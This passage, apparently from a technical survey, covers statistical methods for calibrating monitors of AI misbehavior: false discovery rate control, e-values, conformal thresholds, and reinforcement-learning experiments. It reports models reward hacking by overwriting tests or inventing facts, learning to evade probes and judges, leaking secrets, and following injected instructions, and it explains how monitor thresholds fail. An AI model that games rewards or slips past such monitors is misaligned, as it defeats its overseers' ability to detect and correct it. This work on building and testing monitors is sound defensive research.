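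The decaying-memory FDR gives old alarms less weight. An alarm from j transcripts ago counts as d^j of an alarm, where d is slightly below 1. With d = 0.999, an alarm from 1,000 transcripts ago counts as 0.37, so the guarantee covers mainly recent alarms. When the budget is nearly gone, the operator can also stop testing until old alarms count for little, but transcripts that arrive during the pause go untested. Starting a new budget each day has a similar effect and is easier to explain, but it limits the FDR only within each day.

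### Evidence that can be checked at any time

So far each transcript has had one p-value. An operator may also want to collect evidence on one question over many transcripts and check it as it comes in. Ordinary p-values don't allow this because, as Richter, He and colleagues (2025) warn in *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, each repeat of a standard test as data arrive raises the chance of a false positive. Multiplying p-values doesn't work either. Two p-values of 0.1 have a product of 0.01, but when there is nothing to find, the product of two independent p-values is 0.01 or less 5.6% of the time.

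An e-value is a non-negative number whose expected value is at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true. Large values are evidence against the null. You can think of an e-value as the money a gambler has after betting $1 against the null.

Suppose the null is that a model misbehaves in at most 1% of its transcripts, and a reviewer labels transcripts one at a time. A gambler who suspects that the rate is really 5% can use these odds:

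- A bad transcript multiplies the money by 5%/1%, or 5.
- A benign transcript multiplies it by 95%/99%, or about 0.96.

If the rate is 1%, the expected multiplier is 0.01 × 5 + 0.99 × (0.95/0.99), which is exactly 1. If the rate is lower, the gambler loses money on average. After 100 transcripts, the gambler has $62 if five were bad and eight cents if only one was.

Under the null, no bet is better than fair, whatever happened before it. The expected amount of money therefore never rises above $1, and the product of all the multipliers is itself an e-value. If the gambler plans to stop on reaching $20, the expected amount at the end is still at most $1, so the chance of ever reaching $20 is at most 1 in 20. This result, called Ville's inequality, lets the operator check the total after every transcript and raise an alarm at $20, with at most a 5% chance of ever raising a false alarm.

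### Many e-values at once

Wang and Ramdas's e-BH procedure adapts the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure to e-values. Given K e-values and an FDR limit q, it finds the largest k for which the kth largest e-value is at least K/(qk), then flags the k hypotheses with the largest e-values.

The proof is short and doesn't require the e-values to be independent, because expected values add even when the variables are dependent. If the procedure flags R hypotheses, each flagged hypothesis has an e-value of at least K/(qR). Each false alarm adds 1/R to the FDP, and 1/R is at most q/K times that hypothesis's e-value. The expected e-value of a true null is at most 1, so each true null adds at most q/K to the FDR. There are at most K true nulls, so the FDR is at most q.

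For single transcripts, this protection requires much more calibration data. In a batch of 10,000 with q = 10%, flagging 40 clear cases requires each to have an e-value of at least 2,500. The formula κp^(κ−1) converts a p-value p into an e-value, where the operator fixes κ between 0 and 1 in advance. With κ = 0.1, which is close to the best choice here, a p-value of 0.01 becomes an e-value of only 6.3. Reaching 2,500 takes about 77,000 calibration transcripts, compared with 2,499 for the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure.

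Two recent papers improve the rules for streams of e-values. *e-GAI* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) replaces independence with the weaker condition that a true null's e-value must have an expected value of at most 1, given the past decisions. Under its rules, alarms don't add to the budget but do allow higher levels for later tests. In a search for unusual periods in New York taxi traffic, its two rules made 47 and 46 discoveries, compared with 33 for e-LOND, an earlier rule that is valid under any dependence.

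*Improving online FDR procedures via online analogs of e-closure and compound e-values* (Xu, Fischer and Ramdas, 2026) gives two rules that, like e-LOND, are valid under any dependence, but gain power by reusing leftover evidence from earlier tests. They flag everything e-LOND flags and sometimes more. On the same taxi data with different settings, the two rules found 10 and 16 points inside known unusual periods, compared with 8 for e-LOND. The rules also limit the expected value of the highest FDP that the record ever reaches, which is a stricter guarantee than limiting the FDR.

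An operator may also watch many user accounts at once, each with its own growing record. *Safe, Always-Valid Alpha-Investing Rules For Doubly Sequential Online Inference* (Yao, Sun and Gang, 2025) presents a method for comparing many pairs of options, such as two versions of a web page, in overlapping experiments. For each comparison, the experimenter can make a decision, keep collecting data or drop the comparison. When one comparison reaches a decision, the others still running can immediately use the budget it earns. A similar scheme for accounts would let an operator keep an unclear case open instead of having to clear or flag it.

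### Three hypotheses a monitor can test

An alarm can concern a single transcript (as in the earlier conformal tests), a rate (as in the bet above), or a pattern in how a model behaves.

| Null hypothesis | Evidence | A false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| This transcript is benign | the scores from one transcript | sends a harmless transcript to a reviewer |
| The model does X on at most a set share of prompts of some type | as many new outputs as the operator can afford | reports a pattern that doesn't exist |
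| Misbehavior is no more common than before, or than a set limit | a stream of scored or labelled outputs | reports an increase that hasn't happened |

The answers can differ. A model that has misbehaved in 0.5% of sessions since its release produces bad transcripts, but its rate of misbehavior hasn't changed. A transcript of one break-in is bad, but it doesn't show that the model breaks into servers whenever it gets a certain kind of request. And evidence that the rate has doubled doesn't identify which transcripts a reviewer should read.

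### Searching for patterns of behavior

Madras and colleagues at Google DeepMind used one language model to search for patterns in another's behavior. The first model proposed hypotheses, sent prompts to the second and reported what it found. The test cases were harmless patterns, such as writing longer recipes in French than in English, or drawing mostly right-handed people. The researchers checked each reported pattern with 100 new queries.

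The FDRs of 40% to 95% mentioned earlier came from methods in which the searching model judged whether a pattern was real. FDRs varied by task. On the text tasks, asking the target model about its own habits gave an average FDR of 93%, while an agent that kept a research log gave 27%.

Madras and colleagues then used half of the queries to find hypotheses and the other half to test them, and applied e-BH with an FDR limit of 10%. The average FDR fell to 2% or less on the text tasks and to between 7% and 19% on the image tasks. Madras and colleagues suggest that the results above 10% may come from hypotheses too vague to test properly. The methods also made 36% fewer true discoveries on average.

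Part of this loss comes from having to fix K, the number of hypotheses, before the search. If the researchers allow for 100 hypotheses but test only 20, every e-value has to be five times as high as if they had allowed for 20. Setting K to the number tested isn't safe, because the researchers might stop as soon as one hypothesis looks strong. K would then be small, and the required e-value low, in cases where a hypothesis looked strong by chance.

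Their method, DISCO, uses the number tested but restricts what the search can learn along the way:

1. Choose a hypothesis, either a new one or one already under test.
2. Send the target model a batch of relevant prompts.
3. Compute a p-value from the outputs.
4. Convert it to an e-value and multiply it into the running total for that hypothesis. Stop testing the hypothesis if the total reaches a ceiling (50 in the experiments) or after a set number of batches (three).
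5. When the queries run out, apply e-BH with K equal to the number of hypotheses tested, at a level adjusted for the steps above.

The search chooses what to test next using only the broad range each running total falls in. The guarantee includes an allowance for the remaining risk, which is that a false hypothesis reaches the ceiling by luck. This allowance averaged about 3% in the experiments, so the FDR limit should hold with about 97% probability.

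With an FDR limit of 10%, DISCO made an average of 7.1 confirmed discoveries per run on the text tasks and 6.9 on the image tasks. A similar search with K fixed in advance made 4.4 and 4.1. The measured FDR was about 1% or less for both. A simpler rule that accepts any hypothesis whose e-value passes 10 did nearly as well overall, with 7.9 and 5.9 confirmed discoveries and an FDR of about 1%. But it has no FDR guarantee, and it exceeded its limits in simulations where real patterns were sparse.

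DISCO's proof assumes that each output depends only on the current prompt. This holds for a fixed model without memory, but it could fail if an agent keeps notes between sessions or the developer updates the model during the search. Madras and colleagues also warn that a pattern may hold only for prompts written the way the searching model wrote them.

### Detecting a change in behavior

Richter and colleagues test whether a model still behaves like an earlier version. They send the same prompts to both versions and score each output for some behavior, such as toxicity. A small neural network, trained only on earlier prompts, then bets on how the two sets of scores differ. If φ is the network's output, each prompt multiplies the money by

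(1 + φ(old score) − φ(new score)) / e^ε.

When the two versions have the same distribution of scores, the difference between the two φ terms averages zero, so the bet is fair. The tolerance ε reduces the payout to allow for small changes that the operator doesn't mind. The test reports a change when the money reaches $20.

The researchers removed the safety training from three open models and saved ten versions of each along the way. For Llama 3, the test detected almost 80% of the least altered versions within 2,000 prompts, and it needed fewer prompts to detect larger changes. When they compared each original model with itself, the false positive rate stayed below 5% throughout 4,000 prompts.

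These were broad changes that affected many outputs. Richter and colleagues say their test isn't designed for isolated changes such as backdoors, which alter a model's behavior only when a particular trigger appears. Rare misbehavior is hard for any test of this kind to detect. In the betting example, at its average rate of growth, the money reaches $20 after about 73 labelled transcripts if the misbehavior rate rises from 1% to 5%, but after about 740 if it rises from 0.1% to 0.5%. Richter and colleagues' test also needs a reliable way to score the behavior, which they consider an open problem for deception.

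Reliable labels usually require people, who can check only a small share of the traffic. Cao (2026), in *The First-Order Value of Free Covariates in Budgeted Risk Monitoring*, asks how quickly an operator can detect a rise in errors with a limited number of labels. The operator can observe changes in the inputs without labels, but these changes don't show whether errors have risen. Cao gives the example of a model trained on California census data to predict income. The inputs from Washington, DC, and South Dakota differ from California's by similar amounts. But compared with an error rate of 17.1% in California, the model does better in DC, at 14.9%, and much worse in South Dakota, at 27.8%.

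Suppose the operator labels a share b of items while all is well, and chooses them using only past labels. Cao proves that when labels are scarce enough, the worst-case delay is at least about

log A / h + 1/b,

where a larger A means stricter control of false alarms and h is the most evidence that one item can provide on average. The first part is the time needed to gather evidence and the second is the wait for the next label. An operator who labels every hundredth item may have to wait 99 items after a change before learning anything about it.

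Monitoring the inputs, which requires no labels, can shorten that wait. Cao's alternative starts intensive labelling when the inputs shift, and raises an alarm only if the labels show more errors. In simulations, its delay stayed near 1,300 items as the label budget shrank, while the delay of the fastest of 12 rules that used only past labels rose from 4,692 to 20,601 items.

The trigger has two weaknesses. Its budget applies only to traffic like the original, so after harmless shifts such as the one to Washington, it requested more than 99% of all labels. It can also miss a rise in errors when the inputs don't change. In one such test, with a budget of 0.2%, it failed in all 500 runs to detect the rise within 200,000 items. A rule based on past labels failed in two runs, and a combination of the two methods failed in 49. The combination seems the safest choice for an operator who doesn't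 know what form a problem will take.

Cao used simulations and census data, not language models. An operator could apply the same idea to a misbehavior monitor by using the monitor's scores as the free information. A rise in scores would send more transcripts to reviewers, and only the reviewers' findings could raise an alarm. This would give the operator a reason to investigate a lasting rise in scores, whereas an adaptive threshold would simply adjust to it.

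### Conditions that only data can check

A proof can't establish that its conditions hold for a real model. The bet on a 1% rate is fair only if the reviewers label transcripts correctly. If they mistake 3% of benign transcripts for bad ones, the money will grow in the long run even if the model never misbehaves. A new product feature can change harmless requests overnight and make conformal p-values invalid. Tests such as DISCO use specially written prompts, and a model that can tell these from real requests may behave well on them and badly elsewhere.

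An operator can check some of these conditions by running a rule on labeled transcripts that weren't used to set it up and counting the false alarms. The e-valuator experiments do this for a betting rule applied to AI agents.

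## Experiments on held-out data: do thresholds keep their promised rates?

Since late 2025, several teams have chosen a monitor's threshold using one set of labelled cases and then counted its alarms on another. When both sets came from the same source, the false positive rate usually stayed within the intended limit. But some monitors caught almost no misbehavior at that limit, and others raised several times as many false alarms as intended when the traffic changed.

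### Two guarantees for a single threshold

Schirmer and colleagues tested two ways of setting a fixed threshold for outputs that a monitor scores step by step. Both use a calibration set of benign runs and count a benign run as a false alarm if the score at any step crosses the threshold.

Conformal risk control, which takes its name from *Conformal Risk Control* (2022), uses the lowest threshold for which

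(false alarms among n benign calibration runs + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ ε,

where ε is the limit on the FPR. With 199 benign runs and a limit of 5%, up to nine can cross the threshold, because (9 + 1)/200 is 5%.

As in the conformal p-value, the added 1 represents the new run. The operator doesn't know that run's outcome, so the rule treats it as a false alarm, the worst case.

Angelopoulos and colleagues show that for yes-or-no errors like these, the method is the same as ordinary conformal prediction, so it flags every run with a conformal p-value of at most ε. Unlike ordinary conformal prediction, it can also handle partial errors. If a transcript contains four bad actions and the monitor misses one, the loss is 0.25, and the method can limit the average loss. The loss must lie between 0 and 1 and must never increase as the threshold becomes more cautious. The method can't limit the share of alarms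 that are false, because a higher threshold sometimes removes more real alarms than false ones.

Conformal risk control limits only the average FPR over possible calibration sets. Schirmer and colleagues' other method limits the FPR for all but a small share of calibration sets, such as 5%. It computes an upper confidence bound on the true FPR at each threshold, then uses the lowest threshold whose bound is within the limit. With 199 benign runs and a 5% limit, an exact binomial calculation allows four calibration false alarms, compared with nine under conformal risk control. If the true FPR were 5%, the chance of four or fewer false alarms would be 2.7%, but the chance of five or fewer would be 6.4%, which is too high for 95% confidence.

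### A single threshold against a betting rule

Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues (2025), in *E-valuator*, apply the betting approach to agents. Their null hypothesis is that a run will end in a correct answer. After each step, a small classifier uses all the scores so far to estimate the probability of success. The evidence of failure is then

(odds of failure given the scores so far) / (odds of failure before any scores).

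If 80% of calibration runs succeed, the odds of failure start at 1 to 4, or 0.25. If the classifier later puts the probability of success at 10%, the odds of failure are 9 to 1, and the evidence is 9/0.25, or 36. By Ville's inequality, raising an alarm when the evidence reaches 20 would keep the FPR at or below 5%, however long the run lasts.

This holds only if the classifiers' probabilities are exactly right, which is unlikely for classifiers trained on a few hundred runs. Sadhuka and colleagues therefore offer a version that also calibrates the alarm level. It records the highest evidence reached in each successful run of a separate calibration set, then uses a binomial calculation to choose the level.

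In tests on six datasets with three agents, e-valuator controlled false alarms better and caught more failures than thresholds on the monitor's raw scores, including calibrated ones. On one dataset, stopping runs that looked likely to fail kept up to 90% of the agent's accuracy while using 80% of the tokens.

Schirmer and colleagues found a smaller advantage. They gave both e-valuator versions and both single-threshold methods the same scores and calibration data. One test used mathematics problems, of which Claude Haiku 4.5 solved 90% and Mistral-7B solved 26%. A separate model estimated after each step whether the solution was still correct. Two other tests involved detecting harmful output. One used conversations in which people tried to provoke a model, scored by Llama Guard, a general safety classifier. The other used the FineHarm dataset, scored by a classifier that the dataset's developers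 had trained to detect harm token by token.

Both single-threshold methods and the calibrated e-valuator kept the FPR within its limit in all the tests. The uncalibrated e-valuator exceeded limits of 5% and 10% on Mistral's solutions, as one might expect because it relies on estimated probabilities.

No method caught the most failures on every dataset. The calibrated e-valuator did best on the conversations, where Llama Guard's scores were fairly weak, and the single thresholds did best on FineHarm, where they caught nearly all harmful outputs. On the mathematics problems, the calibrated e-valuator and the high-probability threshold were about equal. These results suggest that using the history of scores helps most when individual scores are poor, though two harm datasets are too few to establish this.

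The single thresholds also raised alarms earlier. They flagged wrong mathematical solutions about halfway through, while the e-valuators took considerably longer. An early alarm saves computation and, in a harmful conversation, reduces how much of the output the user sees.

### What counts as one alarm

These guarantees apply to whole runs. If a threshold instead flags 5% of benign steps, and the steps are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 40% over ten steps, as in Gao's earlier example, and 64% over twenty. Keeping that chance at 5% over ten steps would require an FPR of about 0.5% per step. Calibrating on the highest score in each run avoids this calculation and doesn't require the steps to be independent.

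Raghav (2026), in *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second*, tested an alarm threshold in simulated workplaces. The operator gives one AI agent access to a secret, such as a software access token, and forbids the agent to share it. Another agent can ask for the secret for up to 20 rounds. Before each model call produces any output, a probe on the first agent's activations predicts whether that call will leak the secret. Raghav set the threshold to flag 5% of calls in control episodes, where nobody asks for the secret.

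On new episodes with the model Qwen3-32B, the probe caught 31 of 38 leaking calls, or 82%. In episodes where the agent was under pressure but never leaked, it flagged 5.5% of calls, so the threshold came close to its promised rate even under harder conditions than those used to set it. But only 24% of the flagged calls were leaks, because leaks made up about 2% of all calls. If leaks were 0.1% of calls and the other rates stayed the same, about 1.5% of flagged calls would be leaks.

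Episodes without a leak had a median of 23 scored calls. If flags were independent and occurred at a rate of 5%, about 69% of these episodes would have at least one. The actual figure was 59%, because flags tended to fall in the same episodes. An operator might be able to send every flagged call to a reviewer, but shutting down each agent at its first flag would stop most of the agents that never leaked. A threshold strict enough to flag only about one in twenty episodes without a leak caught 10 of the 38 leaking ones. Raghav chose that threshold on the test episodes, so this result may be slightly optimistic.

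The unit can also be larger than a run. Gao used AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents work with tools whose outputs may contain an attacker's instructions. An agent attempted each case ten times, and Gao counted a false alarm if any safe attempt crossed the threshold, which suits a system that retries its tasks. With an FPR limit of 5%, a monitor based on the visible text caught 2 of 38 unsafe cases. With one attempt per case and a new threshold, it caught 5 of 14. These samples are small, but they show that we can't assume a rate measured for one unit holds for another.

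### Too little calibration data

As Gao calculated, an operator needs at least 59 independent benign cases to be 95% confident that the true FPR is at most 5%. For any limit α and any permitted chance δ of exceeding it, the same calculation keeps (1 − α)^m at or below δ, where m is the number of benign cases. This requires

m ≥ log δ / log(1 − α).

Sadhuka and colleagues derive the same formula, and the calibrated e-valuator never raises an alarm if the calibration set is smaller than this.

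Conformal risk control needs fewer calibration cases because it limits only the average rate. Even if none of the n calibration cases crosses the threshold, the left side of its rule is 1/(n + 1), so meeting a 5% limit requires at least 19 cases.

| Limit on the FPR | Benign cases needed to limit the average | Benign cases needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 29 |
| 5% | 19 | 59 |
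| 1% | 99 | 299 |
| 0.1% | 999 | 2,995 |

These are the smallest sets that allow any alarms, and the resulting threshold may be too high to catch much misbehavior. The cases also have to be independent, so ten attempts at one task count as one case.

Gao's test on ST-WebAgentBench, a benchmark for agents that use websites, had only 23 independent benign cases in its calibration set. That was too few for any threshold to guarantee an FPR of 5%, or even 10%, with 95% confidence. The monitor therefore had no threshold and raised no alarms, so its FPR of zero does not measure how well it works.

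Gao's other three calibration sets had 69, 100 and 372 benign cases. Only the largest was large enough for a 1% limit, which is one practical reason to use 5% or 10% in a small study.

### Good rankings that catch little

A large enough calibration set guarantees the FPR, but the TPR depends on the scores. The table shows Gao's results for monitors that combine a model's activations with the visible text. Two of the four tests measure how well the monitors predict high-stakes requests and refusals rather than misbehavior.

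| What the monitor predicts | AUROC | FPR and TPR with a 5% limit | FPR and TPR with a 10% limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A user's request is high-stakes | 0.957 | 0.7%, 64% | 2.3%, 74% |
| The model will refuse | 0.935 | 2.4%, 72% | 9.1%, 78% |
| An agent will follow planted instructions (AgentDojo) | 0.799 | 0%, 3% | 20.0%, 58% |
| A web agent will fail its task | 0.871 | no threshold | no threshold |

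Another AgentDojo probe, which averages activations over the whole request, had an AUROC of 0.922, meaning that a randomly chosen unsafe attempt scored higher than a randomly chosen safe one about 92% of the time. But the probe caught none of the 38 cases that contained an unsafe attempt at the 5% setting, and only four at the 10% setting.

These results are compatible because AUROC summarizes performance across all thresholds, while an operator uses one that few benign cases exceed. Suppose 8% of safe attempts score higher than every unsafe attempt, and the other 92% score lower than every unsafe attempt. The AUROC is then 0.92, but any threshold with an FPR below 8% catches no unsafe attempts. The AUROC also compares single attempts, while the threshold applies to cases of ten attempts.

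Because the test included only 38 unsafe cases, the probe's true detection rate could be as high as 9%. Gao had set a minimum of 40 such cases in advance and labels the test as having insufficient support. Even at 9%, the probe would be of little use by itself.

More calibration data would do little to make up for weak scores. It reduces the safety margin needed for 95% confidence, so the threshold can be lower, but for the activation probe that predicts refusals, removing this margin raised the TPR at the 5% setting only from 72% to 75%. Better scores can make a much larger difference. At an FPR limit of 30%, Schirmer and colleagues caught over 90% of Mistral's wrong solutions when a separate model checked them, compared with about 50% when they used Mistral's own token probabilities.

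A poor choice of benign examples can hide a score's weakness. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (Kale and Vishwanath, 2026) studied probes that detect planted instructions in AgentDojo's tool outputs. In the usual test, the benign examples come from other moments in the attacked conversations. A classifier with no information about what the texts said, using only seven numbers that included the step number and the text lengths, reached an AUROC of at least 0.96 in applications it had trained on.

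Kale and Vishwanath then compared each attack with the same moment in a run without the attack. Across six models, the median AUROC of standard probes fell from 0.99 to 0.87. At the default threshold of 0.5, these probes flagged a median of 80% of the harmless moments. Probes trained on both these matched pairs and harmless text formatted like an attack flagged 17%.

Recalibration can also sharply reduce detection. In *Auditing LLM Jailbreak Detectors as Hypothesis Tests*, Punjabi tested five detectors of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. The detectors included WildGuard, Llama Guard 4 and OpenAI's moderation tool. Punjabi started from 150 harmless prompts, drawn from two collections that test for unnecessary refusals. At their default thresholds, the detectors rejected between 5% and 92% of harmless paraphrases.

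Punjabi then used paraphrases to set a separate threshold for each prompt. This lowered the false positive rate to 11–23%, but the share of jailbreaks caught fell from 36–100% to 42% for Llama Guard 4 and 10–14% for the other four detectors. At the new thresholds, those four could barely tell jailbreaks from harmless prompts, since they still flagged at least 11% of the harmless ones.

Some of that loss may come from the method rather than the detectors. As with paraphrases used as knockoffs, a paraphrased jailbreak keeps its harmful meaning, so detectors may give it and the original similar scores.

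### When the benign traffic changes

On AgentDojo, thresholds that Gao set for an FPR of at most 10% produced about twice that rate for three monitors. One activation probe flagged 14 of 75 benign cases, or 18.7%. The text-based monitor and the combined monitor each flagged 15, or 20.0%. A different probe, the one with an AUROC of 0.922, raised no false alarms at either setting.

The calibration set had 100 benign cases, enough for 95% confidence in the limit. Gao calculated that if the calibration and test cases came from the same distribution, the chance of 14 or more false alarms would be about 0.17%, even allowing for an unlucky calibration set. A much better explanation is that the two sets differed, since they came from the same benchmark but involved different user tasks.

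The overall rate can also hide large differences between applications. At the 5% setting, the text-based monitor flagged two benign cases, or 2.7%. Both were in the simulated Slack workspace, where they made up 14% of benign cases.

One remedy is to set the threshold on traffic from the application where the monitor will run. Kale and Vishwanath trained probes on two of AgentDojo's four applications and used them in the other two. They set one threshold to flag 1% of normal tool outputs in the training applications and another to flag 1% in each new application, using half of its user tasks. They measured the results on the other half. For the six models, the table gives the range of outputs flagged and the median of attacks caught, counting only attacks that had fooled the agent.

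| | Threshold from the training applications | Threshold from the new application |
|---|---|---|
| Normal outputs flagged, standard probe | 2–11% | 1–3% |
| Normal outputs flagged, probe trained with matched pairs | 1–7% | 1–3% |
| Attacks caught, standard probe | 80% | 87% |
| Attacks caught, probe trained with matched pairs | 82% | 74% |

Local thresholds brought the FPR much closer to 1%, and the standard probe also caught more attacks with them. Both rates can improve because a shared threshold can be too low for one application and too high for another. The other probe caught fewer attacks with local thresholds, because its shared threshold had caught some of them by allowing more false alarms.

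A locally calibrated threshold can still miss its target rate. In applications that the probe had trained on, a local threshold for one model flagged 16% of normal outputs instead of 1%. The number of alarms can also rise if the mix of traffic changes after calibration. Kale and Vishwanath estimate that, in applications the probes had trained on, the probe trained with matched pairs would flag 21,000 of every million tool outputs, using the threshold from the training applications. They estimate that it would flag 32,000 if a tenth of normal outputs contained harmless instructions to a human reader, such as a request to bring a laptop to a workshop.

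A local threshold of this kind needs no attack examples, but it flags 1% of the calibration traffic whatever that traffic contains. If the sample includes unnoticed attacks, the threshold will usually be too high. The operator should therefore check the sample for attacks. The operator should then keep the threshold fixed, because resetting it every week to flag 1% of that week's traffic would be fixed-fraction flagging.

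Calibrating on the probe's own training data causes a similar failure, even if the traffic stays the same. Raghav set a threshold to flag about 5% of the leak-free episodes that the probe had trained on, but it flagged 29% of new leak-free episodes. The probe had adapted to its training episodes, so their scores were a poor guide to how it would score new ones.

What counts as benign can change too. Raghav's probe mostly detects that the agent is about to disclose the secret, whether or not the operator allows it. When Raghav replayed leaking calls under a rule that permitted sharing, the probe's scores stayed essentially the same. In new episodes, at least 97% of disclosures made right after the agent read the secret crossed the threshold, including permitted ones. If a company started letting its agents share some credentials, it would get many more false alarms, even though the agents'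 outputs might look the same as before.

### Limiting missed misbehavior

If the operator has labelled examples of misbehavior, the same calibration methods can limit the share that a monitor misses. Schirmer and colleagues calibrated on wrong mathematical solutions and chose the highest threshold that kept the share of missed errors within a limit. The limit held on new problems, but strict limits led to many false alarms, especially for Claude. Schirmer and colleagues write that e-valuator can't guarantee such a limit, although Sadhuka and colleagues note that swapping the two hypotheses could provide that guarantee.

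*Conf-Guard* (Zhang, Hwang and Loaiza-Ganem, 2026) applies the idea to jailbreaks that unfold over several turns. The researchers calibrate on malicious conversations labeled with the turn at which each one succeeds. Their rule must end a chosen share of such conversations before the user sees a harmful response. They found no violations of this guarantee across 78 combinations of datasets, settings and classifiers. It also held with calibration sets of only 15 to 60 malicious conversations.

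A rule that ended every conversation immediately would also satisfy the guarantee, so a rule's value depends on how many harmless conversations it interrupts. With the threshold set to stop 5% of harmless conversations, the best version of Conf-Guard let through 3% to 13% of attacks by an AI attacker. On two datasets with prompts from human testers, it let through 20% and 47%. Testing a monitor on attacks that are easy to generate may therefore overstate how well it works.

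Zhang and colleagues also calibrated on some attack strategies and tested on others, and the guarantee held in most cases but not all. A threshold set for a fixed FPR doesn't have this problem, because its calibration set contains no misbehavior.

### Models that adapt

Conformal methods can handle an attacker who adapts within a conversation. Suppose a developer repeatedly picks an attacker at random from a fixed pool and asks that person to jailbreak the model. Each attacker may change tactics from turn to turn, but the conversations are still exchangeable. They stop being exchangeable if attackers learn which conversations the monitor ended and return with better tactics.

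A model that learns to avoid a monitor creates the same problem. The outputs in these experiments came from models that weren't learning from the monitor's alarms. *A uniform improvement to conformal risk control via a generalization of e-closure* (2026) presents a way to improve any valid risk-control rule, but it also assumes that the prediction model stays fixed and the data are exchangeable.

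A limit on the FPR can still hold after some kinds of adaptation because it depends only on benign outputs. If a model finds a new way to cheat and its other outputs stay the same, the monitor will still flag the promised share of benign runs. However, the TPR could fall to zero, and a limit on missed misbehavior would fail because the calibration examples would no longer resemble how the model cheats. If the model also changed its ordinary outputs, for instance by writing shorter explanations, the limit on the FPR could fail too.

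Held-out tests can't measure how quickly a model would find such gaps. Kale and Vishwanath didn't study attacks optimized against their probes. Raghav tested only leaks of exact strings, which a simple text filter would also catch, not reworded or encoded ones. A model is under the most pressure to find gaps when the alarms affect its reward in training, since each update can then change both its misbehavior and its benign outputs.

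## Training experiments: when the model learns from the alarms

In reinforcement learning, a model writes many answers to each task, a program or another model gives each answer a reward, and an update makes answers with higher rewards more likely. If a monitor's alarms affect those rewards, the model learns from the alarms too.

### What an alarm does to an update

An alarm can lower the flagged answer's reward (a penalty), remove the answer from the update (screening), or send it to a more careful labeler, whose verdict the model then learns from.

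Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) compared penalties and screening in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, in three environments with loopholes. In the first, the model writes code and can overwrite the function that tests it. In the second, it answers medical questions and gets half credit for agreeing with a patient's wrong guess. In the third, it writes short biographies and gets extra reward for detail, so it can raise its reward by inventing facts. They ran each setup ten times, changing the order of the training data each time.

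Each training step used 256 answers, 16 for each of 16 prompts. The training algorithm, GRPO, compares an answer's reward with the average for the same prompt. A false alarm that carries a penalty therefore lowers the reward of one honest answer and makes the other 15 look better than they are. A screened answer drops out of the comparison, so the model learns nothing from it.

### What a 5% false positive rate costs

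Wong and colleagues aimed for a false positive rate of 5% on validation data. If no hacking occurs and that rate holds, the monitor flags an average of 12.8 honest responses per step, or 5,120 over the 400 steps of a coding run. If the false alarms are independent, 56% of the groups of 16 responses contain at least one false alarm.

In the coding environment, a correct solution earned 3 points, code that compiled earned another 0.5, and the standard penalty for setting off an alarm was 3. An honest, correct answer that set off an alarm therefore earned 0.5, the same as a wrong answer that compiled and set off no alarm.

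The alarm rate missed its target even before the model's training began. The coding probe was trained on examples of deception in other settings, and its thresholds were set in those settings too. The same thresholds gave very different results on held-out coding responses.

| FPR aimed for | FPR on coding responses | TPR on coding responses | False alarms per 256 honest responses |
|---|---|---|---|
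| 1% | 0.8% | 13% | 2 |
| 5% | 9.6% | 51% | 25 |
| 10% | 39.7% | 88% | 102 |

The language-model judges had thresholds based on coding data, but their whole-number scores made it hard to set a threshold that flagged 5% of honest responses. The main judge flagged 3.5%, and another judge flagged 11.1% even at its strictest setting.

### Why calibration decays

Even if the model never cheats, training changes its honest answers, so they are no longer exchangeable with the calibration set and the false positive rate can rise or fall.

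Penalizing flagged answers during training makes them rarer, whether or not the alarms are correct, so the false positive rate (FPR) tends to drift down. The true positive rate (TPR) may also fall if honest and cheating answers set off alarms for similar reasons.

This seems to have happened in one of Wong and colleagues' runs, which used a low threshold. The probe flagged about 60% of responses at the start and almost none by step 400. The model never hacked, so these alarms were all false, and anyone watching the alarm rate would have thought the monitor was improving. But the share of hacks the probe flagged in a stored set from other runs had fallen from 89% to 48%. Neither the alarm rate nor the model's answers showed this loss. An operator could check for it by periodically rescoring a stored set of known hacks with the current model.

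Keeping a second monitor in reserve may not be enough. In three training runs with penalties from one judge, that judge's accuracy fell by 43%, and the accuracy of three judges not used in training fell by 30% to 34%.

### Random errors and systematic ones

Models learned to evade both probes and judges in these experiments, and most coding runs with a simple penalty still ended in hacking. To find out how much of this was due to the monitors' inaccuracy, Wong and colleagues built simulated monitors that took the true label of each response and flipped it at random 10%, 30% or 50% of the time.

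The simulated monitors with 90% and 70% accuracy matched or beat real monitors of similar or higher accuracy at suppressing hacking and preserving the model's coding performance. The real probe was 76% accurate on held-out responses, and the real judge was 86% accurate. A model can't learn to exploit random errors, because they don't favor any type of answer. Real monitors err on particular types of answer, and training can shift the model toward those types.

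With the 90% monitor, honest attempts also earned a higher average reward than hacking. A successful hack earns 3.5 points before penalties, and a 90% chance of losing 3 points reduces the average to 0.8. An honest attempt earns 0.5 points for compiling, plus 3 points about 35% of the time, the solve rate when hacking began to rise sharply. Subtracting 0.3 for the 10% chance of a false alarm leaves an average of about 1.25.

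The same arithmetic gives a simple condition for any monitor. If hacks always pass the tests, all code compiles, and the penalty equals the reward for a correct solution, then honest attempts pay better when

TPR − FPR > 1 − solve rate.

With a solve rate of 35%, the TPR must exceed the FPR by more than 65 percentage points for hacking to earn less reward on average than honest attempts. The 90% monitor has a gap of 80 points. The real judge, with a TPR of 67% and an FPR of 3.5%, falls just short at 63.5, and the real probe has a gap of only 41. The 70% monitor has a gap of 40, so hacking should still have earned more under it. Average reward therefore doesn't explain how it did as well as the real monitors, although those mostly failed, so matching them didn't take much.

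A model gains less by cheating on easier problems because it can solve more of them. When Wong and colleagues replaced hard problems with easier ones, raising the initial solve rate from 20% to 49%, the share of unmonitored runs that ended in hacking fell from 100% to 60%. Heavier penalties also suppressed hacking but increased the pressure to evade the monitor. Under the heaviest of the penalties that scaled with the probe's score, 40% of runs collapsed, and the model stopped producing correct solutions.

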